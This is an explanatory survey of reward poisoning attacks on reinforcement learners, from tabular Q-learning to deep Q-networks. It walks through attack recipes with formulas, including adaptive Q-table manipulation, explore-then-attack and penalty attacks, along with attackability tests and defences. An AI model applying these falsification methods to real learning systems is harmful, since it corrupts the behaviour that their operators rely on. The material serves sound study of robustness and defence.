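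When an attack falsifies rewards only for non-target actions, the total falsification depends on how often the learner takes those actions. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, so the share of episodes in which it strays from the apparently best policy shrinks to zero. The total falsification then also grows more slowly than T. A Q-learner that keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate is not a no-regret learner. It strays in a constant share of steps, so the total falsification grows in proportion to the length of the run.

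*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the saving disappears in some environments if rewards must stay within a fixed range. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and episodes of two steps, with no discounting. The learner can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching earns 1 in either. All rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay.

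From the first state, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. At worst, the attacker reports a reward of 0 for switching. The learner then stays in the second state and earns the true reward of 0.6, so switching still looks better. If the attacker could report −0.2 for switching, the total for that path would fall to 0.4 and the attack would work.

The proof depends on the rule that the attacker never changes the rewards of target actions. Without that rule, the attacker could teach the target policy at once by reporting 1 for staying and 0 for switching, which are both within the allowed range. But the learner would then stay at almost every step, so the attacker would have to falsify almost every reward. The bound on rewards therefore increases the number of rewards the attacker must falsify but doesn't prevent the attack.

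The same is true of the reservoir example. Its true costs lie between −10 and 30, so a learner that rejected anything outside that range would reject a cost of 101 but accept a cost of −6 for shutting the valve on a full reservoir. Falsifying that single entry is enough to make the learner adopt the target policy, but the attacker would have to change the cost by 36 at almost every step once the reservoir was full.

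Rangi and colleagues also show how an attacker can keep the total low despite the bound, by changing actions as well as rewards. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. In the two-state example, a learner that tries to switch stays where it is and earns nothing for that step, so it can no longer reach the 0.6 by switching. Changing actions alone would not be enough, because the attacker could at best turn each switch into a stay, which makes the two choices equal.

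Against learners whose regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T, the combined attack needs a total falsification of roughly √T, and so does a reward-only attack if rewards are unbounded. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,000 units over a million episodes and 10,000 over a hundred million. No attack can succeed against every such learner with a total that grows more slowly than √T. Rangi and colleagues point to BARBAR-RL, whose regret under a total corruption of C is on the order of √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, this regret grows more slowly than T, so the learner does not adopt the target policy.

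### A test for cheap attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues ask when an attacker whose total budget grows more slowly than T can teach a given target policy. They study linear MDPs, in which d numerical features φ(s,a) describe each state-action pair. The expected reward at step h of an episode is the weighted sum φ(s,a)·θₕ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features, so the Q-values are too. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

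They call an environment attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack with such a budget makes it follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. To decide this, they look for false reward weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin m:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{m,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad & m\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge m + Q^\dagger_h(s,a),\\
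& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
& \|\theta^\dagger_h\|_2\le\sqrt d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes the target action better than every other action a by at least m. The second leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged, so the attacker falsifies nothing while the learner follows the target policy. Both apply only at steps and states that the target policy visits. The third limits the size of the false weights. The first two are linear and the third is a convex quadratic, so standard software can solve the programme. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest achievable m is positive.

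Shared features can make an environment hard to attack. Suppose each episode is a single choice, in state A or state B with equal probability. The target action has features (1, 0) and reward 0.2 in A, and features (0, 1) and reward 0.8 in B. The other action has features (½, ½) in both states. The second constraint fixes the weights at 0.2 and 0.8, so the other action must be worth 0.5. In A, this is 0.3 more than the target action is worth, so the best m is −0.3.

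The attacker can report a reward of 0 each time the learner tries the other action. But the learner fits one set of weights to all its data, and its many unfalsified records of the target actions pull its estimate for the other action back toward 0.5. The learner then tries that action again, and the attacker has to falsify another reward. A tabular Q-learner would be easier to attack because it keeps a separate entry for each action and would record the 0 there.

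The positive half of the proof resembles the argument above about the amount of falsification. If the best m is positive, the attacker reports rewards from θ† whenever the learner leaves the target policy. The learner in effect faces a fixed MDP in which each departure adds at least m to its regret. The number of departures is therefore at most the learner's regret divided by m, which grows more slowly than T. Each departure requires a bounded amount of falsification.

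For the negative half, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that resists every cheap attack. They use LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q-values to all past data by least squares and adds a bonus to actions it is unsure about. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose a cheap attack makes this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode. It then visits each state-action pair on the target policy's route a number of times proportional to T.
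2. The total falsification grows more slowly than T, so the average falsification per visit goes to zero, and the learner's Q-values along that route approach the true ones.
3. The learner is still choosing the target actions late in the run, so its estimates, including the bonuses, rank them first.
4. Combining the true weights along the directions that the target actions' features span with the learner's fitted weights in the remaining directions gives a solution of the programme with m of at least 0. This is impossible if the best m is negative.

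Step 4 also has to satisfy the limit on the size of the weights. To ensure this, the proof replaces the standard algorithm's constant penalty on large weights with one that grows as √t, where t is the episode number. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the modified algorithm is still a no-regret learner.

The "if and only if" claim therefore holds under definitions that a practitioner may not share. Success means that the target action is strictly best at every state and step the target policy visits. An attacker who would accept a slightly different policy may succeed where the programme predicts failure, although an extension covers sets of target policies that visit the same states. The argument for the case where the best m is exactly 0 is narrower, because it considers only attacks of the form the programme describes. Most importantly, a negative result shows only that one learner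 resists the attack, and a tabular Q-learner in the example with states A and B has no such protection.

The programme also treats limits on rewards differently from Rangi and colleagues. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count the two-state example as a special case with a best m of −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. That figure assumes that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. With one feature per state-action pair, the programme's limit on the weights would allow a reward of about −1.9 for switching, and the attack would succeed. The figure also assumes that episodes can start in either state. If they always started in the first, the target policy would never visit the second, and the attacker could report 0 for everything there with little falsification overall.

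Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the programme's predictions on four standard tasks: the small grid FrozenLake and three control tasks with continuous states. The control tasks are not naturally linear, so the researchers trained neural networks to find features that make each one approximately linear. The training is random, and the programme classed the features from some runs as attackable and those from other runs on the same task as robust. For each task they collected 100 sets of features of each kind and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the environment.

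Each attack was judged by whether the learner ended up showing the target behaviour and whether the total falsification fell below a straight line fitted to the start of the run, which suggests that the total was levelling off. The table gives the percentage of runs that matched the prediction.

| Task | Target behaviour | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: behaviour learned | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: behaviour not learned |
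|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Miss the goal | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The predictions of success are more convincing than the predictions of failure, because a working attack proves that one exists. The programme that predicted failure also produced the attack used in these runs, so the robust cases show that this attack fails but don't rule out others that would succeed. In MountainCar, 12% of the learners that the programme classed as robust still adopted the target behaviour.

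Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested how errors in the model affect the verdict. They generated linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions, ten features and ten steps, then added Gaussian noise to the reward weights. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, the verdict stayed correct in at least 98% of cases where the best m was more than 0.1 from zero, but in only 60% of cases where it was closer. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. This matters because in the control tasks the features are the part a neural network has to learn.

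## Attacks that react to what the learner has learned so far

In a consistent attack, the attacker fixes the false rewards in advance, and the learner comes across them as it explores. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks at the learner's current Q-table before choosing each false reward. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that an adaptive attack can teach the learner a target policy in tens of steps, while a consistent attack takes thousands. To do this, the attacker must be able to change individual rewards by a large amount.

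### Waiting for random exploration

In Zhang and colleagues' five-state chain, each episode starts in the state next to the goal. The attacker wants the learner to go left only in the leftmost state, which is three moves from the start. A false reward there has no effect until the learner reaches that state.

The learner takes a random action 10% of the time. Once it has found the goal it prefers going right, so it goes left on only 5% of its steps, and its first move left takes 20 steps on average. Moving further left also takes 20 tries on average, and each of the 19 failures sends the learner back one state. If $T_k$ is the average time to get from k moves left of the start to k + 1 moves left, then

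$$T_0 = 20, \qquad T_k = 20 + 19\,T_{k-1}.$$

The three moves take 20, 400 and 7,620 steps, or 8,040 in total. The table gives the same calculation for other chains, counting the goal as a state. The last column assumes the Q-table ranks left first in every state, so the learner goes right on only 5% of its steps.

| States in the chain | Average steps to the leftmost state, preferring right | Average steps, preferring left |
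|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 420 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8,040 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 152,840 | 4.4 |
| 12 | about 7 trillion | 11.0 |

The recursion is rearranged from one in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The closed formula they derive from it gives different numbers and appears to be a mistake.

For consistent attacks in general, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps off target is at most of order L⁵, where L is the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. With random exploration, L can grow exponentially with the number of states. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that every consistent attack is slow. The evidence for slowness comes from examples like the chain.

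*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a harsher example called a combination lock. Each episode starts in a special state, and during the first half only one action keeps the learner there. Any other action sends it away for the rest of the episode, and it earns nothing. A learner that starts with a table of zeros sees only zeros until it happens to pick the right action at every step of that half. With two actions and episodes of 40 steps, this takes about a million episodes.

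The delay comes from the exploration rule. Jin and colleagues proved that Q-learning avoids this delay if it starts with high Q-values and adds a bonus to the values of rarely tried actions. Its regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and the episode length. Such a learner's own exploration leads it to the false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that departures from the target policy become rare if, under the false rewards, every departure reduces the learner's total reward.

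That result covers only states the target policy visits. In the chain, the target policy goes straight from the start to the goal and never visits the leftmost state, so by this standard an unattacked learner already does what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues require the Q-table to match the target policy in every target state, including those the learner rarely reaches.

### Leading the learner to each target

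Zhang and colleagues' fast adaptive attack uses false rewards to bring the learner to the states where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Rank the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. Take the first target state where the learner's preferred action is still wrong, and find the quickest route to it.
3. After each of the learner's moves, change the reward just enough to make the table favour that route. In the target state itself, favour the target action.
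4. Once the target action ranks first there, go on to the next target state, while keeping the target actions in the states already taught.

For step 3, the attacker computes Q′, the value the updated entry would have after an honest reward. If the learner took an unwanted action, the attacker lowers its entry to just below that of the wanted action. If the learner took the wanted action, the attacker raises its entry to just above all the others. With a margin m and step size α, the changes to the reward are

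$$-\frac{\bigl[Q'-Q(s,\text{wanted})+m\bigr]^+}{\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\bigl[\max_{b\neq\text{wanted}}Q(s,b)-Q'+m\bigr]^+}{\alpha}.$$

The superscript plus again replaces negative numbers with zero, so the attacker changes nothing if the unpoisoned update already puts the actions in the order the attacker wants. The rule printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign on the margin in the first case, which would leave the unwanted action ahead.

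Suppose the learner in the five-state chain starts with a table of zeros and a step size of 0.9. It goes right and reaches the goal, where the true reward of 0.9 would raise the entry for going right to 0.81. The attacker wants the learner to go left, which has an entry of 0. To push the entry for going right 0.01 below that, the attacker subtracts 0.82/0.9 ≈ 0.911 from the reward. The entry for going right becomes −0.01, so after one false reward the learner prefers to go left.

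The attacker starts with the farthest target state because teaching the learner an action in one state can make another state harder to reach. If the attacker first taught the learner to go right in the second state from the left, the learner would turn back there and reach the leftmost state only through a random move.

The attack isn't always the fastest possible. When the learner goes left in the leftmost state, the attacker rewards the move, so the learner keeps hitting the wall until it happens to go right. It takes 20 steps on average to go right, unless the episode ends first. An attacker could avoid this delay by lowering the Q-table entry for going left, so that the learner goes right, and then lowering the entry for going right even further as the learner leaves.

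An attacker can do all this without access to the learner's memory. The Q-learning update contains no randomness, so an attacker who knows the initial table, the discount factor and the step sizes can keep an exact copy of the table by watching every step. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines an adaptive attacker more broadly, as one whose false rewards depend on any of the agent's past interactions. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, make a similar distinction for models that learn online from human feedback, and compute certified limits on the damage a reacting attacker can do.

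### The polynomial bound and its price

Suppose there are S states, A actions and k target states, and episodes last at most H steps. If Δ is large enough for every change the fast adaptive attack calls for, Zhang and colleagues bound the expected number of steps off target by

$$\frac{k\,SAH}{1-\text{rate}}+\frac{A}{1-\text{rate}}\left(\frac{A}{\text{rate}}\right)^{k}D,$$

where "rate" is the learner's exploration rate. D is the longest expected journey between any two states when the learner follows the quickest route apart from its random moves.

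The first term covers the time spent teaching the routes. The second covers travel. It contains the factor A/rate once for each target state because the action taught in an earlier state may lead the learner the wrong way, and the learner may then need a particular random move to get past that state. The bound therefore becomes infinite as the exploration rate approaches zero, although ranking the farthest states first often prevents the problem.

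In grid worlds, D is at most of order S², so the whole bound is polynomial in the number of states, S, if k grows no faster than log S. The bound can still grow quickly. With four actions and 10% exploration, the factor is 40ᵏ, or about S^3.7 when k = ln S.

The chain has a target action in every state before the goal, so k grows with the chain's length and the bound is exponential for the chain too. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the adaptive attack's speed on the chain, which is an experimental result.

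The attack also needs a large per-step bound. Zhang and colleagues define Δ₄ as a bound above which the attacker never has to trim a change. They give no formula for it, but found by simulation that it is 1 for the five-state chain. This is more than seven times Δ₃ (0.132), the bound above which their consistent attack is certain to succeed.

Δ₄ depends heavily on the step size, because the attacker divides the required change in the entry by α. In a table trained on unpoisoned rewards for the chain, going right from the start is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 0.539. To reverse that order in one update, the attacker must change the reward by just over 0.40 if α is 0.9, but by just over 36 if α is 0.01. If the step size shrinks during training, reversing the order gets harder the longer the learner has trained. Keeping a target action ahead is easier, because the attacker only has to cancel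 the change that the normal update would make to the entry, and that change is itself proportional to α.

Even unlimited false rewards can't always make an attack fast. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) studied how quickly teachers with different powers can teach a Q-learner any policy. The weakest teacher controls only the rewards, as in reward poisoning. The hardest environments for it have a long corridor of states, in each of which the correct action moves the learner on with some probability p and every other outcome traps it until the episode ends.

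To cross the corridor, the learner must choose the correct action at every step, and that action must work each time. With ten steps, a probability p = 0.5 that the correct action works, and a 10% chance of choosing a wrong one, each crossing takes about 2,900 episodes on average, even after the attacker has taught the learner the correct actions. If the correct action always worked, it would take about three. False rewards can change which action the learner prefers, but not where that action leads. This is consistent with the polynomial bound because D itself grows exponentially with the length of such a corridor.

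### The attacker's own MDP

The fast adaptive attack is a hand-written recipe. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treat the attacker's task as an MDP of its own:

- Its state consists of the learner's state, action and next state, the honest reward, and the learner's whole Q-table.
- Its action is the amount the attacker adds to the reward, between −Δ and Δ.
- Its transitions combine the learner's update, the learner's next choice of action and the environment's response.
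- Its cost is 1 at every step where the table disagrees with the target policy.

Attackers can then use reinforcement learning to find an attack. The 0-or-1 cost gives little guidance, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a sum over the target states of how far the best unwanted action's Q-value exceeds the best target action's, plus a margin. The attacker can't list every possible state of the Q-table, because its entries are continuous and a 10 × 10 grid with four moves has about 400 of them. Zhang and colleagues used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

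There may be no efficient way to find the fastest attack. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues proved that finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard, because it includes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which the teacher must lead the learner through every state. Their proof assumes the teacher can also choose among the possible next states, so it doesn't directly apply to an attacker who controls only rewards.

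McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a result more favourable to attackers, but mainly for victims that have stopped learning. They split each step into four moments, at which the attacker can alter the environment's state, the victim's observation, its action and its reward, respectively. If the victim's policy is fixed and there are finitely many possible rewards, the attacker's problem becomes an MDP whose size is polynomial in that of the original. Standard planning methods can then find an optimal attack in polynomial time.

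This adds little for attacks that poison only the rewards. A victim with a fixed policy and no memory ignores its rewards when it acts, so the best attack is to report whichever allowed value the attacker prefers. McMahan and colleagues also extend the construction to victims with finite memory by adding the memory to the attacker's state. But the problem must then include the victim's policy for every possible memory. If a Q-learner in the five-state chain rounded each of its eight entries to one of 100 values, there would be 10¹⁶ possible tables, which makes an algorithm that is polynomial in that number impractical.

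McMahan and colleagues also treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker makes the best response to it. An optimal defence is the policy that does best against that response. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. The victim can find an optimal defence in polynomial time, by working backwards from the last step, if the attacker cannot falsify observations, the victim sees the true state, and the task has a fixed length and finitely many rewards.

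In their test on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, the attacker could act in two unguarded regions. The usual optimal policy earned 3 without an attack, but −100 when the attacker falsified observations and −160 when it changed actions. The defence chose a path between the two regions and still earned 3. None of these attacks changed rewards. The game also defines the victim's payoff as the reward it receives, even if that reward is false, whereas a victim of reward poisoning needs to protect its true reward.

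### The chain and grid-world experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptive attacks on the five-state chain as they had tested the consistent attack, with 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps.

| Attack | Per-step bound Δ | Average steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast adaptive, refined by TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The first two results aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by five times as much, but the larger bound probably explains little of the difference. The consistent attack took 9,430 steps, close to the 8,040 steps that the learner was calculated to take to wander to the leftmost state, and larger false rewards there would not make it arrive sooner. Zhang and colleagues also used TD3 to search for better consistent attacks, but these improved only slightly as Δ rose from 0.1 to 1 and remained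 slow.

The adaptive attacks had less of an advantage as Δ fell. It shrank quickly, and at Δ = 0.1 they were no faster than the consistent attacks. At that bound, the attacker can lower the reward for reaching the goal only from 0.9 to 0.8, which is still well above 0.539, the true value of going left from the start. One false reward is therefore no longer enough to turn the learner around, and the attacker has to rely much more on random moves.

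The victims' constant step size of 0.9, which the convergence theorems don't cover, also helps the adaptive attack. Each update replaces 90% of the old entry, so a single false reward can erase nearly everything the learner had learned about an action. Zhang and colleagues report no results for small or shrinking step sizes, where the same attack would need to change rewards by much larger amounts.

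The 13 steps of the refined attack don't include the attacker's preparation. TD3 trained for five million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps), so the attacker needs an accurate simulation of both the environment and the learner. The figures also measure only time, not the total amount by which the attacker falsifies rewards before the learner adopts the target policy or while the attacker keeps it in place.

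Zhang and colleagues tested how the attacks scale on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with Δ = 2. The time off target grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best consistent attack they found, and linearly for the adaptive ones. If these runs also lasted 100,000 steps, we can't tell from the longest chain how slow a consistent attack would be, because the measured time off target could not exceed 100,000 steps. The linear growth is better evidence, because the adaptive attacks finished long before any such limit.

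Without the hand-written attack as a starting point, TD3 never taught all the target actions in four experiments, on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10 × 10 grid with two different target policies. It taught only those in states the learner visited often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TD3's own random exploration rarely found the others, a difficulty similar to the one that slows a consistent attack. When TD3 learned corrections to the fast adaptive attack, it taught every target action.

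On the grid, the corrections helped more with one target policy than with the other. In both policies, the target states form a path, so a learner that enters at the beginning is led through the rest. The fast adaptive attack always starts by teaching the top-left corner, the state farthest from the learner's starting point. The first policy's path begins in that corner, and TD3 improved the attack only a little. The second policy's path has the corner in the middle, and TD3 cut the time to teach the whole policy from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

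## Attacks on unknown environments and on deep Q-networks

A seller who fakes purchases to raise a product's ranking in an online shop falsifies the reward from which the ranking system learns. The seller doesn't know how shoppers respond to each ranking or which algorithm the shop runs. An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute the break-even reward for an action, but can estimate the environment from observations or make the penalties so large that exact values don't matter.

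### Explore, then attack

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the seller as its example and studies an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learner. The attacker faces a sequence of L learners, each of which trains for T steps in the same environment. The attacker's cost is the average, over all these steps, of the change to the reward plus a fixed penalty λ whenever a learner departs from the target policy.

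An attacker who knew the environment could use a discounted version of the formula from Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 work. It leaves the rewards of the target actions alone and lowers the reward of every other action a by

$$\Delta^*(s,a)=\Bigl[\,Q^\dagger(s,a)-V^\dagger(s)+\frac{m}{\mu(s)}\Bigr]^+.$$

Here V†(s) is the target policy's value under the true rewards, and Q†(s,a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the target policy. The margin m and the share of time μ(s) play the same roles as before, except that μ(s) is now discounted. To make the drone fly back and forth across its destination, the attacker has to lower the reward for holding near it by 0.526 plus a margin, which puts that reward just below the break-even value of 0.474.

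An attacker with only rough estimates of Q† and V† can still carry out the attack by using the highest plausible Q† and the lowest plausible V†, but must change the reward more. If each estimate is uncertain by 0.3, the attacker lowers the reward by 1.126 instead of 0.526.

To estimate the environment, the attacker needs data on every action in every state, but the learner chooses the actions. A learner that has found a good policy rarely tries anything else. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, called U2, therefore begins by replacing every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss. All actions are then equally good, so a capable learner has to keep trying them all.

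The proof uses two other environments, one in which a particular action is slightly better than the rest and one in which it is slightly worse. A learner that has rarely tried the action can't tell these environments apart, so it will probably choose wrongly in one of them. A learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies must therefore try the action often. The guaranteed number of tries is proportional to 1/α², where α is how close to optimal the learner's final policy is. Halving α, all else equal, guarantees the attacker four times as much data.

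The attacker sees the honest rewards before it replaces them. After each learner, it computes confidence ranges for the mean rewards and the transition probabilities. It stops exploring when these ranges guarantee that it will change each reward by at most a tolerance η more than a fully informed attacker would. It then uses one consistent falsification on all the remaining learners. With high probability,

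$$\text{average cost}\;\le\;\frac{k_0}{L}\,c+\bigl(\max\Delta^*+\lambda+\eta\bigr)\frac{N(T)}{T}.$$

The first term is the cost of exploration. Exploration uses k₀ learners, a number that grows only logarithmically with L, and costs at most c per step. In the second term, N(T) is the maximum number of steps on which a learner takes clearly suboptimal actions. For a no-regret learner, N(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average cost falls towards zero as the number of learners and the length of training increase.

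The version of Q-learning that Jin and colleagues analysed, which adds bonuses for rarely tried actions, meets this condition. A Q-learner that takes random actions at a fixed rate doesn't, so even if the attack teaches it the target policy, the attacker has to keep poisoning rewards when it randomly departs from that policy. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state, which holds if episodes can start in any state.

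The attack can require a lot of data. One example is an episodic task with two states, two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, as in the drone problem, with γ = 0.9. With 1,000 learners, a failure probability set to 1%, a noise parameter of 1 and a tolerance of 1, the stopping rule requires more than 16 million visits to each state-action pair. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies that figure by about 10,000. These numbers come from worst-case confidence ranges, and an attacker who accepted more risk could stop much sooner.

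The attacker's exploration phase is also easy to notice, because the first learners receive rewards unrelated to their actions. An attacker who has already watched enough unpoisoned learners can skip this phase, and Rakhsha and colleagues prove a separate bound for that case.

More recent work also covers attackers with limited knowledge. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) studies attacks made while the learner is training. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) added a black-box version to their test for attacks that need little poisoning. In this version, the attacker first estimates the linear model, then runs the same test and attack. Experiments support this version, but the formal guarantees cover only an attacker who knows the environment.

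### Deep Q-networks and the theory they lose

U2 counts visits to each state-action pair, which is impossible if the states are camera images or joint angles. A deep Q-network (DQN), which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2013, replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

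$$\bigl(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b;\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

The learner stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which reduces the correlation between training samples. It computes the targets with a target network, θ⁻, which is an older copy of its weights. In the standard version, it refreshes this copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

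With experience replay, a DQN can train on the same false reward more than once. A learner that draws 32 records for each new one it stores uses each record 32 times on average before discarding it. A DQN is harder to copy than a tabular Q-learner because it starts from random weights and trains on randomly drawn records.

The convergence theorem for tabular Q-learning doesn't apply to deep Q-networks. The Bellman operator is still a contraction, but fitting a network to its output can increase the errors again. This can happen even in a model with a single weight w. Let the estimated value of a first state be w and that of a second state be 2w. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, an update at the first state adds 0.8αw to the weight, and an update at the second subtracts 0.4αw. With α = 0.1,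 w grows about 37-fold over 100 rounds of one update at each state. The values in a table would converge to zero under the same conditions.

The proof of the band of width Δ/(1−γ) around $Q^*$ also fails for a DQN, because it requires that larger rewards never produce smaller Q-values. A DQN uses the same weights for all states, so raising the value of one state can lower the value of another. The safety thresholds that Zhang and colleagues derived from the band therefore don't apply to a DQN.

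As in the earlier theory, falsifying rewards consistently amounts to training the learner in a different MDP, but there is no proof that a DQN finds the best policy there. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) instead assume that a good deep learner will, with high probability, find a near-optimal policy in any fixed environment and take actions close to the optimal ones on most steps.

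### Penalties that need no model

Under that assumption, an attacker can damage a learner without estimating anything. Xu and colleagues propose two attacks, both built on a randomly generated policy. The first punishes the learner for taking the random policy's action, and the second punishes it for taking any other action. In a maze with walls, the first attack may be enough, because blocking one turn can cut off the only route to the exit. In an open space, the learner can walk around a forbidden direction, so the second attack does more harm by teaching it to follow the random policy. Under both attacks, the learner soon avoids the punished actions, so the attacker needs to falsify few rewards.

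Xu and colleagues tested these attacks on eight simulated control tasks. The table gives results for one of them, Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. It shows the scores of two deep learners with continuous actions, TD3 and SAC, averaged over ten runs. Each run's score is that of the best policy the learner found in 600,000 steps. Without an attack, both learners score about 3,500.

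| Share of steps falsified | TD3, random action punished | TD3, other actions punished | SAC, random action punished | SAC, other actions punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 159 | 963 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 23 | 1,501 | 55 | 2,901 |

Punishing actions close to the random one destroyed TD3's performance once the attacker could change 1% of the rewards, and SAC's at 2%. Punishing the other actions worked less well, and for both learners it did less damage at 2% than at 1%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so that reversal may be due to chance.

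The attacker chooses which 1% of rewards to corrupt, so it can change nearly every reward for a punished action while the learner still tries that action. Corrupting a random 1% would shift each action's mean reward much less. The individual changes are also large. On Hopper, each is 25 points, while the average reward per step differs by about 4 points between the worst and best policies. Across the eight tasks, the change is between 3.3 and 6.7 times the task's corresponding range. In MountainCar, every honest reward is −1 and the attacker changes rewards by 2.5, so a simple check on the range of rewards would expose the attack there.

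The DQN results are less uniform. Xu and colleagues tested two variants. A dueling DQN splits each Q-value into state value and action advantage, and a double DQN uses one network to pick the best next action and another to value it. The attacks worked in most cases but failed in some, including against the dueling DQN on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not have met their assumption there. If so, a learner that trains poorly can resist an attack because it also learns poorly from the poisoned rewards.

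Cruder attacks did little harm. Lowering rewards at random moments has the same average effect as subtracting a constant, which is harmless if all episodes have the same length. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker would have to falsify rewards constantly. When the attacker could alter at most 1% of steps, sign reversal reduced TD3's score on Hopper only from 3,502 to 3,157. Other researchers have used sign reversal to test defences, and Xu and colleagues warn that testing against a weak attack can give a false sense of security.

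*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) uses the same idea to teach a chosen policy. The attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the reward for any other action. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, the penalty grows with the distance from the target action. The penalty depends only on the state and action, so the attack is a consistent falsification that leaves any noise in the true reward in place, although Xu and Singh call it "adaptive".

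For a tabular learner, the formula for Δ* implies that applying the same penalty to every non-target action teaches the target policy if the penalty exceeds the largest amount by which any of those actions beats the target action. In the drone example, any penalty above 0.526 is enough. An attacker who knows nothing about the environment can therefore succeed by guessing a high penalty, and estimating the environment mainly allows smaller changes to the rewards.

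For deep learners, Xu and Singh bound the expected total falsification by assuming that, except with probability p, the learner departs from the best policy on at most a share δ of steps. The bound over T steps is (δ + p)TΔ, where Δ is the penalty. With δ + p = 0.05 and a penalty of 3, the bound for a MountainCar run of 240,000 steps is 36,000, or 0.15 per step. The assumption has to hold in the poisoned environment, and for a deep learner the only way to check it is to run the attack.

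The attack was tested on a double dueling DQN in MountainCar and on TD3 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With a large enough penalty, the learners took actions close to the target ones on most steps. If the penalty was too small, they behaved much like unpoisoned learners, as the tabular theory would suggest.

The attack's effect could also last after the attacker's budget ran out. The learner mostly kept to the target actions because it rarely tried the others, and so collected few unaltered rewards that could correct its mistake. An attacker that also rewarded the target actions did worse, because it used up its budget early and every unaltered reward after that contradicted what the learner had learned from the attack.

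### Choosing the moment to attack

In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) limit how many batches of training data the attacker may change. They attack policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of ranking actions by Q-value. Such a learner typically discards each batch after using it, so a false reward is not replayed in later updates.

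The attacker doesn't know the environment, but it trains an imitation of the learner on the same data. For each new batch, it compares the policies the imitation would learn from the original and falsified data. It attacks only if the difference between them ranks high among those it has seen so far. To judge which changes would hurt the learner, it also estimates the true value of the learner's behaviour from the original rewards. Sun and colleagues call the attack "black-box" when the attacker can't see the learner's weights, but it must still know which algorithm the learner uses.

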